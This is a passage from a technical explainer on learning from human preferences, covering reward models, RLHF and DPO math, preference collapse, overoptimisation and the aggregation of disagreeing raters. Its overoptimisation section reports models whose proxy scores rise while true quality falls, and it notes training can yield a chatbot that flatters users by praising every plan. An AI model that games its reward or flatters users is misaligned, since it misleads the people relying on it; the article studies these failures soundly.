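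The regret account also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise good decisions when they see them. The 2022 paper concedes that this is less true where people lack expertise. The raters haven't seen the café's accounts, so even if they considered what would happen next, the score would reflect only their forecast of the consequences.

How the developer asks also affects what people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people in the delivery game leaned towards regret without prompting. Training people to judge by summed reward or by regret moved their choices towards the measure they were taught, and rewording the question had a similar effect in some settings. The researchers note that most language-model training compares single replies, where the two accounts largely coincide.

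### How well reward models predict choices

Developers test a reward model on comparisons held out of its training, and count how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose. Random guessing gets 50%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports 79.8% for its best model on a set of real human votes. On the same votes, earlier open reward models scored about 59–64%, and the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67–68%. The new models used the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and their gain came from 26 million carefully selected pairs. In an older family of reward models, no variant with a modified loss beat the original on average. Flaws in the data seem to limit accuracy more than flaws in the formula do.

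Accuracy falls on some new material. *Open Rubric System* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series and found that it scored 79.6% on one set of votes but 64.0% on newly collected question-answering pairs and 76.3% on writing. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model predicted the winner of 87.5% of decisive votes on mathematics and 71.5–74.2% in the other domains, while a public one ranged from 57.3% to 70.8%. A more capable general model isn't necessarily a better predictor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with about 62% of 10,000 Chatbot Arena votes when used as a judge in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well models predict individual users' preferences and found none above 76% in any subject area.

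Some published figures are much higher because the tests contain clearer cases. The Skywork model that predicted 79.8% of human votes scored 97.8% on RewardBench, a standard test built largely from pairs where one answer is clearly better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) introduced a harder version on which models score about 20 points lower.

Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement among raters, which no model can remove. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons between research reports, and treats this as the practical upper limit for a model's accuracy. Its own model reached 65.7%. The true limit may be higher. Two café raters picked at random agree 58% of the time, but a model that always predicts B matches a random rater 70% of the time. By the same reasoning,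 if experts agree 71.4% of the time, the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting a single expert's choice is between 71% and 83%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs.

Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores. A reward model that gave B a lead of 5 would correctly predict the same 70 clicks as one that gave it a lead of 0.85, although a lead of 5 predicts that 99% of raters will choose B.

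## Maximising the score: reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation

A reward model that fits the café record scores answer B 0.85 higher than answer A, a gap that predicts raters will choose B 70% of the time. The finished chatbot may give B much more or less often than that, depending on how strongly the developer trains for high reward and how often the model gave each answer before that training.

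### The RLHF objective

In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the developer looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The average runs over the training prompts and the answers the policy gives to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. For each prompt, it is the average logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's, with each answer weighted by its probability under the policy. It is 0 if the two models' probabilities match for every answer, and positive otherwise.

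Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B about half the time each. A policy that gives B 70% of the time has a KL of 0.08, and one that always gives B has a KL of 0.69. But a policy that always gives an answer the reference model gave one time in a million has a KL of 13.8. The penalty therefore discourages a policy from producing very unlikely text much more strongly than it discourages it from dropping one of several common answers.

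A's reward is 0 and B's is 0.85. At β = 1, a policy that stays at 50% B scores 0.42 on the objective, one that moves to 70% B scores 0.51, and one that almost always gives B scores 0.16. At β = 0.1 the penalty hardly matters, so the 70% policy scores 0.58 and the policy that almost always gives B scores 0.78.

A language model writes by sampling one token at a time, so the developer can't differentiate the average reward directly, as they can with the prediction error in pretraining. Rafailov and colleagues explain that this is why the stage relies on reinforcement learning.

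### The policy that maximises it

The best policy has a formula. For one prompt, write π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of an answer y, and define a new policy π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π*:

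r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

If we put this expression into the objective in place of the reward, the reference model's probabilities cancel and leave

objective = β log Z − β × KL(policy ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL term is never negative and is 0 only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser.

Ideal training multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1. Adding 100 to every reward changes nothing because the extra factor also appears in Z and cancels, so the reward's arbitrary zero point doesn't matter here. Answers that score well become more common, and so do their other traits, which can include agreeing with the user.

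In the café example, the factor for A is 1 and the factor for B is exp(0.85), or about 2.33. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 1, it ends up giving B 70% of the time, the same as B's share of the clicks. Dividing the reward by β raises the factor to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 the factor for B is 2.33 to the tenth power, about 4,800. The table shows B's share of the chatbot's answers for the café record and for one with a much closer split.

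| β | Raters split 70–30 | Raters split 51–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 98% |

The same arithmetic applies to the invented pairs from the discussion of Bradley–Terry scores, where fixing a typo raised an answer's score by 2.94 and avoiding a dangerous dose of medicine raised it by 0.20. If both answers in a pair start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the trained policy practically never gives the answer with the typo but still gives the dangerous dose 12% of the time, because the score gap is larger for errors that raters notice more reliably.

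### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the 51–49 split to show what happens with no penalty. The reward model correctly gives the majority's answer a slightly higher reward, so a policy that maximises reward gives that answer every time and never gives the one that nearly half of the raters preferred. The paper uses the term *preference collapse* for cases where the trained model's answers almost never reflect a minority preference.

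A penalty doesn't fully prevent collapse, and it adds a bias of its own. At β = 1, the formula multiplies the raters' odds by the reference model's odds. If 70% of raters prefer B but the reference model gives it only 10% of the time, the ideal policy gives it 21% of the time. If the reference model gives B 1% of the time, the ideal policy gives it about 2%. In Xiao and colleagues' formal analysis, a reference probability already close to 0% or 100% stays there after training, even if the reward model is perfect. The ideal policy reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model starts with even odds. Lowering β moves the policy towards always giving the majority's choice, while raising it keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

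Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from real models and found that the probability the reference model gave to one answer over the other was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's probabilities were more evenly spread. They suggest that length partly explains this, because the probability of an exact text shrinks with every added token. This weakens the evidence a little. A model could be a thousand times more likely to write one particular encouraging reply than one particular cautious reply and still be cautious half the time, because each attitude can be worded in countless ways.

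Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, so that the ideal model reproduces the raters' split. Applied directly, it made a small model write gibberish, because nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless and the bonus rewarded those too. They then limited the bonus to answers that were reasonably probable under the reference model. This reduced the gap between the fine-tuned model's odds and the reward model's odds by 29% on one model and 41% on another, according to a statistic designed to measure that gap.

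It isn't obvious that a developer should want the match. If a question has one right answer, a model should give it every time, and Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Even for those questions, a chatbot that praises the café plan to a random 70% of users and urges caution on the other 30% can't ensure that the people who want caution get it.

Variety can also disappear among equally good answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. All valid answers then have the same factor, so ideal training would keep them in the same proportions as before. The paper argues that a real model usually can't represent that ideal exactly. Among the policies it can represent, a small β favours the one with the highest share of valid answers, which may be one that repeats a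 few safe answers.

### Overoptimisation

So far we have assumed that the reward accurately reflects what raters would choose, but real reward models make mistakes. *Overoptimisation* means training past the point where the quality the score was meant to measure starts to fall, even though the score keeps rising.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. The reference model has three possible answers to a prompt: a good one (true quality 0.9), a mediocre one (0.6) and a bad one (0.4). It produces the first two 49% of the time each and the bad one 2%. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose only the bad answer has that feature. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula for the ideal policy gives these results.

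| β | Share of bad answers | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Lowering β moderately mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one. As β falls further, the bad answer's slightly higher reward outweighs its rarity. A developer who tested the reward model on typical pairs would have found nothing wrong, because the model ranks the two common answers correctly.

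Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this pattern carefully in language models. Having people judge answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. When they optimised against the smaller models, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

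With d as the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the gold reward in the reinforcement learning runs closely followed

gold reward = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The size of the policy made little difference to where the peak came.

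In these experiments, the KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings, and they used no penalty in most of their runs.

They also show that if a reward model's errors were ordinary random noise, unrelated to quality, choosing higher-scoring answers would keep improving quality, though by less than the scores indicated. A fall in quality therefore means either that the noise includes rare, extreme errors or that the errors depend on the kind of answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. This error causes no decline because the reward still ranks all answers correctly. With an imperfect reward model,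 quality can rise and then fall, rise throughout, or fall from the start.

The amount of preference data limits how far training can safely go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the highest achievable gold reward grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the useful KL distance grows with the logarithm of that number, so ten times as much data supports at most about 2.3 more units of KL. Moving the policy further risks fitting the reward model's errors.

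The slow growth is better established than its exact form, since a plain logarithm fitted some of the results about as well. Aouad and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers from a fixed model, or reweighted those answers with the exp(r/β) formula, instead of training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences and policy training to later work.

Overoptimisation also occurs with the rubrics that some developers now use in place of a reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run in which a model trained on medical rubrics was also scored on a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the outside score fell 22 points from its peak.

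Collecting new comparisons helps because raters then see the answers the policy has started to favour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain.

New ratings can expose overoptimisation, because an overoptimised model gives answers that the raters themselves would reject. They would not expose what happens to answer B, because a model that praises every café plan is giving raters what they chose and would appear to be working as intended.

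### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same ideal policy and works backwards. RLHF goes from comparisons to a reward and from the reward to a policy. But the formula for π* also gives the reward if we know the policy:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

This looks useless at first, because Z is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. The Bradley–Terry model, however, needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels when we subtract:

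r(B) − r(A) = β log(π*(B)/π_ref(B)) − β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A))

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a rater picks B over A, with no separate reward in it. The developer then replaces π* with the policy in training, written π, and fits it to the recorded choices with the same loss that RLHF uses for its reward model:

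loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) ]

m = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

The quantity m is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. An answer has a high implicit reward if the policy is more likely to give it than the reference model was, and β converts that change into units of reward.

On the café record, DPO arrives at the same policy as RLHF. As with a separate reward model, the loss on the 100 clicks is lowest when B's lead is 0.85. If the starting policy gives A and B equally often, that lead equals β times the logarithm of B's new odds. At β = 1, the odds are 2.33 to 1, so the policy gives B 70% of the time. At β = 0.1, the logarithm is 8.5 and the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so the policy gives B 99.98% of the time, even though its implicit reward still implies that 30% of raters prefer A.

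Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Under mild conditions, every set of rewards that fits the Bradley–Terry model has a policy that expresses it, apart from the arbitrary zero point, so DPO doesn't rule out any reward that RLHF could have learned. Although DPO drops the reward model, both methods have π* as their solution if data is unlimited, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model is flexible enough to represent any policy.

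Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They point out that DPO rewards improvement over the reference model, so its loss can fall while the policy still favours the answer raters rejected. They conclude that the two methods have the same objective only if the reference model isn't too biased against the preferred answers. In the café example at β = 1, the condition fails whenever the reference model gives B less than 30% of the time.

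But RLHF has the same property. If the reference model gives B 10% of the time, the ideal RLHF policy gives it 21% of the time, and so does the policy with the lowest DPO loss. This also follows from the equations in the paper. Yang and colleagues have identified a real weakness, since neither method guarantees that the preferred answer becomes more likely than the rejected one. Their proposed fix adds a constraint to enforce this, which changes the target that the two methods share.

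### Unanimous comparisons, IPO and KTO

The shared solution assumes that the data show how strongly people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose the developer asks one rater about the café instead of 100, and that rater picks B. The record is now unanimous, so a larger lead always has a lower loss, and no finite lead fits best. DPO can keep lowering the loss by increasing B's odds without limit, whatever the value of β, so the penalty no longer holds the policy near the reference model. This isn't rare. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) describes preferences as deterministic in most cases.

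RLHF trains its reward model on the same loss as DPO, so the model's scores also tend to grow. But the developer can stop training the reward model while the preferred response's lead in score is still moderate, and β then applies to that finite reward in the reinforcement learning stage. With DPO, the developer can't fix the reward before optimising the policy, because there is no separate reward-training stage.

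Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which avoids the problem by giving each comparison a finite target. Write h for the gap in log probability ratios, which is the lead m without the factor β. IPO's loss is

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The loss now penalises overshooting the target as much as undershooting it by the same amount. If raters disagree, some clicks pull h towards 1/(2β) and others towards −1/(2β), so h settles at their average. The table compares B's share under the two methods, starting from equal odds.

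| Comparisons | β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 for B | 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 70–30 for B | 0.1 | 99.98% | 88% |
| Unanimous for B | 1 | approaches 100% | 62% |
| Unanimous for B | 0.1 | approaches 100% | 99.3% |

IPO changes the target that DPO optimises, though the new target is still a function of raters' choices. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that both methods are cases of one general objective, which maximises some increasing function of the probability that raters prefer an answer, minus a penalty. DPO uses the log odds, which grow without limit as agreement nears 100%. IPO uses the probability itself, so going from 90% to 100% agreement counts the same as going from 50% to 60%.

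Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers marked good or bad, not pairs. It maximises a utility function based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people weigh gains against losses. This utility is calculated using the marks and doesn't measure how much an answer helped anyone.

### What a fixed set of pairs leaves open

Unlike RLHF, standard DPO never scores new answers. Its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each stored pair. Suppose the reference model gives A 10% of the time, B 10%, and other answers the remaining 80%. One policy moves to 14% for B and 6% for A. Another moves to 7% for B and 3% for A, and gives other answers 90% of the time. Both have odds of 7 to 3 for B over A, so they have the same loss on the café record, even though the second policy has made the preferred answer less likely than it was under the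 reference model. In the ideal solution, the rewards of the other answers would determine the choice between these policies, but the 100 clicks contain no information about those rewards.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect *likelihood displacement*: the loss falls steadily while preferred answers become less probable. The effect is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as rewordings, but catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, including some that mean the opposite. The catastrophic form can occur even when training on a single prompt. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared models before and after DPO and found that both chosen and rejected answers became much less probable. Like earlier work, it links this to the similarity of the two answers, since lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other when they share most of their wording.

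Some loss of probability for the preferred answers is expected, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often train the reference model on those answers first, so almost any movement away from that model makes them less likely. In their experiments, quality rose at first as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only later.

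The same experiments show that methods without a reward model also overoptimise. The researchers trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. A model, GPT-4, again judged quality. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. With a weak penalty, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the data. IPO and larger models were less prone to the decline.

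How accurately DPO's implicit reward ranked the pairs was almost unrelated to how good the summaries were, so a developer who watches only the training statistics could miss the decline in quality. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) also tried correcting for length, which DPO tends to exploit, but this didn't stop overoptimisation.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose training several policies on separate parts of the data and combining them so that an answer becomes more likely only where the policies agree. They prove that this works in a simplified setting with no limit on what the model can represent, and report good practical results.

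### Limited model capacity

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers to possible prompts, so it can't set each answer's probability independently. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this can make DPO move the model in the wrong direction even with unlimited, perfectly clean data. An estimator is misspecified when the true solution isn't among those it can produce. DPO then finds the available solution that best fits the comparisons, which depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

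Their example has three answers with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a model that initially gives each a third of the time. The model has a single adjustable number, and raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Raters usually prefer the first, so DPO raises the number, which also makes the second answer, the best of the three, less likely. At β = 10, the best answer falls from 33% to 30% and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.97. RLHF with accurate rewards would take all three answers into account, lower the number, and raise the best answer to about 35%. If most comparisons had been between the first and second answers, DPO would have lowered the number too.

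The example is extreme, since real models have billions of adjustable numbers, and the general analysis applies when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. It also gives RLHF the advantage of an accurate reward, which a real reward model wouldn't have. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that even with no limit on capacity, when people's preferences don't fit a single score, DPO's solution generally has no simple formula and depends on how the developer samples the pairs.

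Gopalan and colleagues tested a modified DPO with extra variables that absorb the part of the reward the policy can't represent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a general preference dataset and gave it a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after standard DPO and 39% after the modified version. Standard DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects they list, including history, where it fell from 38% to 33%. The test measures knowledge rather than whether people like the answers, so the lower history score doesn't show that DPO failed on its objective.

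## How one score averages over people who disagree

A reward model fitted to the café record represents the raters as one person who picks answer B 70% of the time, but there may be no such person. Perhaps 70 of the raters always want encouragement and the other 30 always want to hear about the accounts. RLHF and DPO would still train the chatbot for an imaginary rater whose preferences fall between those of the two groups.

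*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for information that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, and anything the rater knew that the prompt didn't mention. Since the reward model receives only a prompt and an answer, its one score has to cover every context.

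### Average win rates

Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons between all the candidate answers to a prompt, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted Bradley–Terry scores then rank the answers by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. This way of ranking is the *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed as a voting rule in the 18th century.

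The proof uses the balance described earlier. At the best fit, the clicks' pushes on each answer's score cancel, so the model predicts as many wins for an answer as the answer actually had. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted wins, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implicit reward produces the same ranking.

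If everyone has the same utilities (numbers for how good each answer is for a person), ranking answers by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by utility, but the two rankings can differ when people disagree. Shirali and colleagues give an invented example with three equal-sized groups of users who want summaries of different lengths.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
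| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average but the highest win rate, because two of the three groups prefer them to short ones and two prefer them to long ones. With the noise in this example, they win only 50.3% of their comparisons, a lead of 0.013 in score. If people always picked the option they liked better, medium summaries would win 67%, and a policy trained with β = 0.1 from equal odds would write them 99.8% of the time.

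Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count is usually criticised for favouring bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. That can also be an advantage, because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide would be dangerous.

An answer's win rate also depends on which other answers it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, and varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top option changed for 136. The estimates rest on an assumed model of choice and the options aren't chatbot answers, so these figures show that rankings can depend on the mix of comparisons, but not how much they do in real training data.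 In chatbot data, that mix depends on what the model wrote. If it produced ten paraphrases of answer B, every other answer would be compared with B more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

Two common features of training change the rule further. First, some developers have several raters judge each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which turns a 60–40 split into 100–0 before fitting begins. The scores then rank answers by how many other answers they beat in a majority vote. Second, a real reward model can't score every answer independently. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model can sometimes rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better.

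### How noise reveals strength of feeling

With only two answers, an answer's average win rate is the share of choices it receives. In an invented example, utility runs from 0 to 1. For 60% of users, answer x is worth 0.6 and answer y is worth 0.5. For the other 40%, x is worth 0 and y is worth 1. Most users slightly prefer x, but the average utility is much higher for y (0.70) than for x (0.36).

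Suppose each person chooses between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the score difference equal to the difference in utility times s, a measure of how sharply people choose. Which answer wins then depends on s.

| s | Majority picks x | Minority picks x | All users pick x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.7% | 38% |
| 16 | 83% | almost never | 49.9% |
| 50 | 99% | almost never | 60% |

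At s = 5, the majority's preference is so slight that 38% of their choices go to y, while the minority hardly ever picks x. The minority's stronger preference therefore counts for more, and y wins. At s = 50, nearly everyone picks the answer that is better for them, so a difference of 0.1 produces almost as reliable a vote as a difference of 1. x wins 60–40, and the reward model scores it 0.39 higher than y. Training with β = 0.1 from equal odds would give a model that produces x 98% of the time, which is another case of preference collapse. The winner changes from y to x near s = 16.

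So more reliable raters can lead to a worse policy. But noise helps only if people make more mistakes on the pairs they care less about. In the earlier example of a dangerous dose of medicine, most raters couldn't see the difference in the pair with the highest stakes, so they chose at random. Noise of that kind hides how much the choice matters.

The developer also can't tell from the clicks whether the sharpness s is 5 or 50, because the clicks depend only on s times the utility difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose the answer they like better, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. They also show that the fitted scores do rank answers by average utility if hidden context shifts each answer's utility by an independent draw from the same distribution. The invented case violates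 this condition, because users disagree more about x (0.6 against 0) than about y (0.5 against 1), and the same split between users causes both disagreements.

### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. A policy's distortion is the best average utility any policy could reach divided by its own average utility, so a distortion of 1 means no loss. In the invented case at s = 50, a policy that always gives x has a distortion of 0.70/0.36, or 1.94. A method's distortion is the highest distortion it produces over all possible populations of users.

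Some loss is unavoidable. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

For all but small values of s, this is very close to s/2. Another invented population, with s = 5 and many possible answers, shows why. About 9% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other 91% get nothing from the special answer and 0.04 from each of the rest. The first group's strong preference for the special answer exactly balances the second group's faint preference against it, so every pair of answers splits 50–50 and nothing in the record identifies the special answer. Yet its average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 for each of the others.

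Gölz and colleagues extend the limit to users who make several comparisons, as long as the method rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. RLHF meets this condition.

They prove that RLHF without a penalty for leaving the reference model has distortion of at most the square of the unavoidable amount. DPO has the same solution in their setting, so the limit applies to both methods.

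| s | Chance of picking an answer that is better by 0.1 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF and DPO, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5 | 25 |
| 50 | 99% | 25 | 625 |

When s is large, the true worst case for RLHF lies between about s and this upper limit. Any guarantee is possible only because people's choices are noisy. Older voting researchers assumed that people always choose what they prefer, and under that assumption the worst case for the Borda count has no upper limit.

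Restricting how far the policy can move from the reference model makes the worst case much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, which we can fill in with invented numbers at s = 5:

| Users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Almost everyone prefers c, and c appears in the comparison data 200 times as often as a or b. Nearly all the information about a and b therefore comes from comparisons with c, which they usually lose. Answer b wins 3.6% of these because a few people like it very much, and a wins 3.2%, so b gets the higher score. This does harm only if the policy can't switch to c. Suppose the reference model gives a and b about equally often, and c so rarely that the policy can't make it common without moving further from the reference model than training allows. The policy then has to choose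 between a and b, and strong training pressure moves it to b. Its average utility is 0.03 when it could have been 0.19, a distortion of about 6.5.

Users asked to compare a and b directly would pick a 71% of the time. The developer has few comparisons of a with b, and a single score per answer can't fit all three pairs, so the model fits that rare pair poorly. The loss in this construction grows exponentially with s. At s = 10, with c about 25,000 times as common as the others and only one user in 5,000 favouring b, the distortion is about 500. If the developer also chooses which answers to pair, instead of drawing each one independently, distortion can be arbitrarily large even at a fixed s.

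### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback* avoids the problem by not reducing the comparisons to one score per answer. The developer trains a model to predict how often people would prefer one answer to another, then looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy within the same distance of the reference model. This is a Nash equilibrium of a contest between two policies, and the developer approaches it by having the policy compete against versions of itself.

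In the example above, the Nash policy would favour a, because a beats b directly. When preferences form a cycle, the policy mixes the answers, so in the earlier cycle of frank, kind and brief answers, it produces each one a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of this method never exceeds the unavoidable amount, whatever the reference model, the allowed distance from it or the way the developer samples the pairs. The proof relies on trapping the S-shaped choice curve between straight lines, because averages pass through straight lines unchanged. For any two policies P and Q with average utilities U(P) and U(Q), it gives

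win rate of P over Q − ½ ≤ s × (U(P)/4 − k × U(Q))

where k is [1/(1 + exp(−s)) − ½]/s, which is about 0.099 at s = 5. Let P be the Nash policy and Q the best policy allowed. P wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least 0, and U(P) must be at least 4k times U(Q). At s = 5, that is 39% of the best possible average, or a distortion of 2.5. The corresponding proof for RLHF has to compare both the chosen answer and the best answer with the pool of sampled alternatives, so it uses the straight-line bound twice and the factor appears squared.

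The guarantee is for the worst case, and the Nash method doesn't always do better than RLHF. With only x and y, both methods give whichever answer wins more often once the penalty is negligible. At s = 50 that answer is x, and the Nash policy has the same distortion as RLHF, 1.94.

### Whether RLHF is as bad as the bound suggests

The exponential loss occurs only when the answers in the comparison data differ greatly from those the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study that case for RLHF with clipped rewards, where scores are limited to a fixed range. They find that distortion then grows only in proportion to s, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.

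When the comparison data and the reference model don't match, distortion in the "representative" regime grows roughly as s × B. B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. Because B is a logarithm, a moderate mismatch adds little distortion. In the example with a, b and c, answer c makes up 99% of the sampled answers, so if the reference model gives it one time in a million, the logarithm of the ratio is 13.8. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

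That conclusion fits some training recipes better than others. For InstructGPT, the imitation-trained model generated answers for raters to compare and also served as the reference model, so the compared answers should have been similar to the reference model's. The Olmo 3 pairs described earlier came from two models of very different sizes, so at least one must have differed from the reference model. A developer using such pairs has less reason to rely on the favourable result. Even when the answers come from the reference model, growth in proportion to s allows a substantial loss if people choose sharply.

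Both results treat average utility as the goal, which may or may not amount to welfare, and assume that each user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Gölz and colleagues also put all users' utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1, give everyone the same s, and treat the raters as a random sample of the users. They analyse one prompt at a time, with a policy that can represent any mix of answers. These assumptions don't cover raters who click without a view or who choose an answer because it is longer, so the theorems don't limit the losses that such clicks cause.

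### User types

Shirali and colleagues divide the population into *user types*, each with its own reward function, and ask what a single policy should maximise. They show that comparisons can support only a weighted average of the types' rewards, with equal weight for each person as the natural choice. This is because each type's reward has an arbitrary zero point. Moving the zeros doesn't change which answer has the highest average, but a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off type" would give different results depending on where the developer put them.

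This average gives more weight to people who choose more consistently, because a reward in the Bradley–Terry formula is utility multiplied by choice sharpness, s. Average reward ranks answers by average utility only if s is the same for everyone or if differences in s happen to cancel out.

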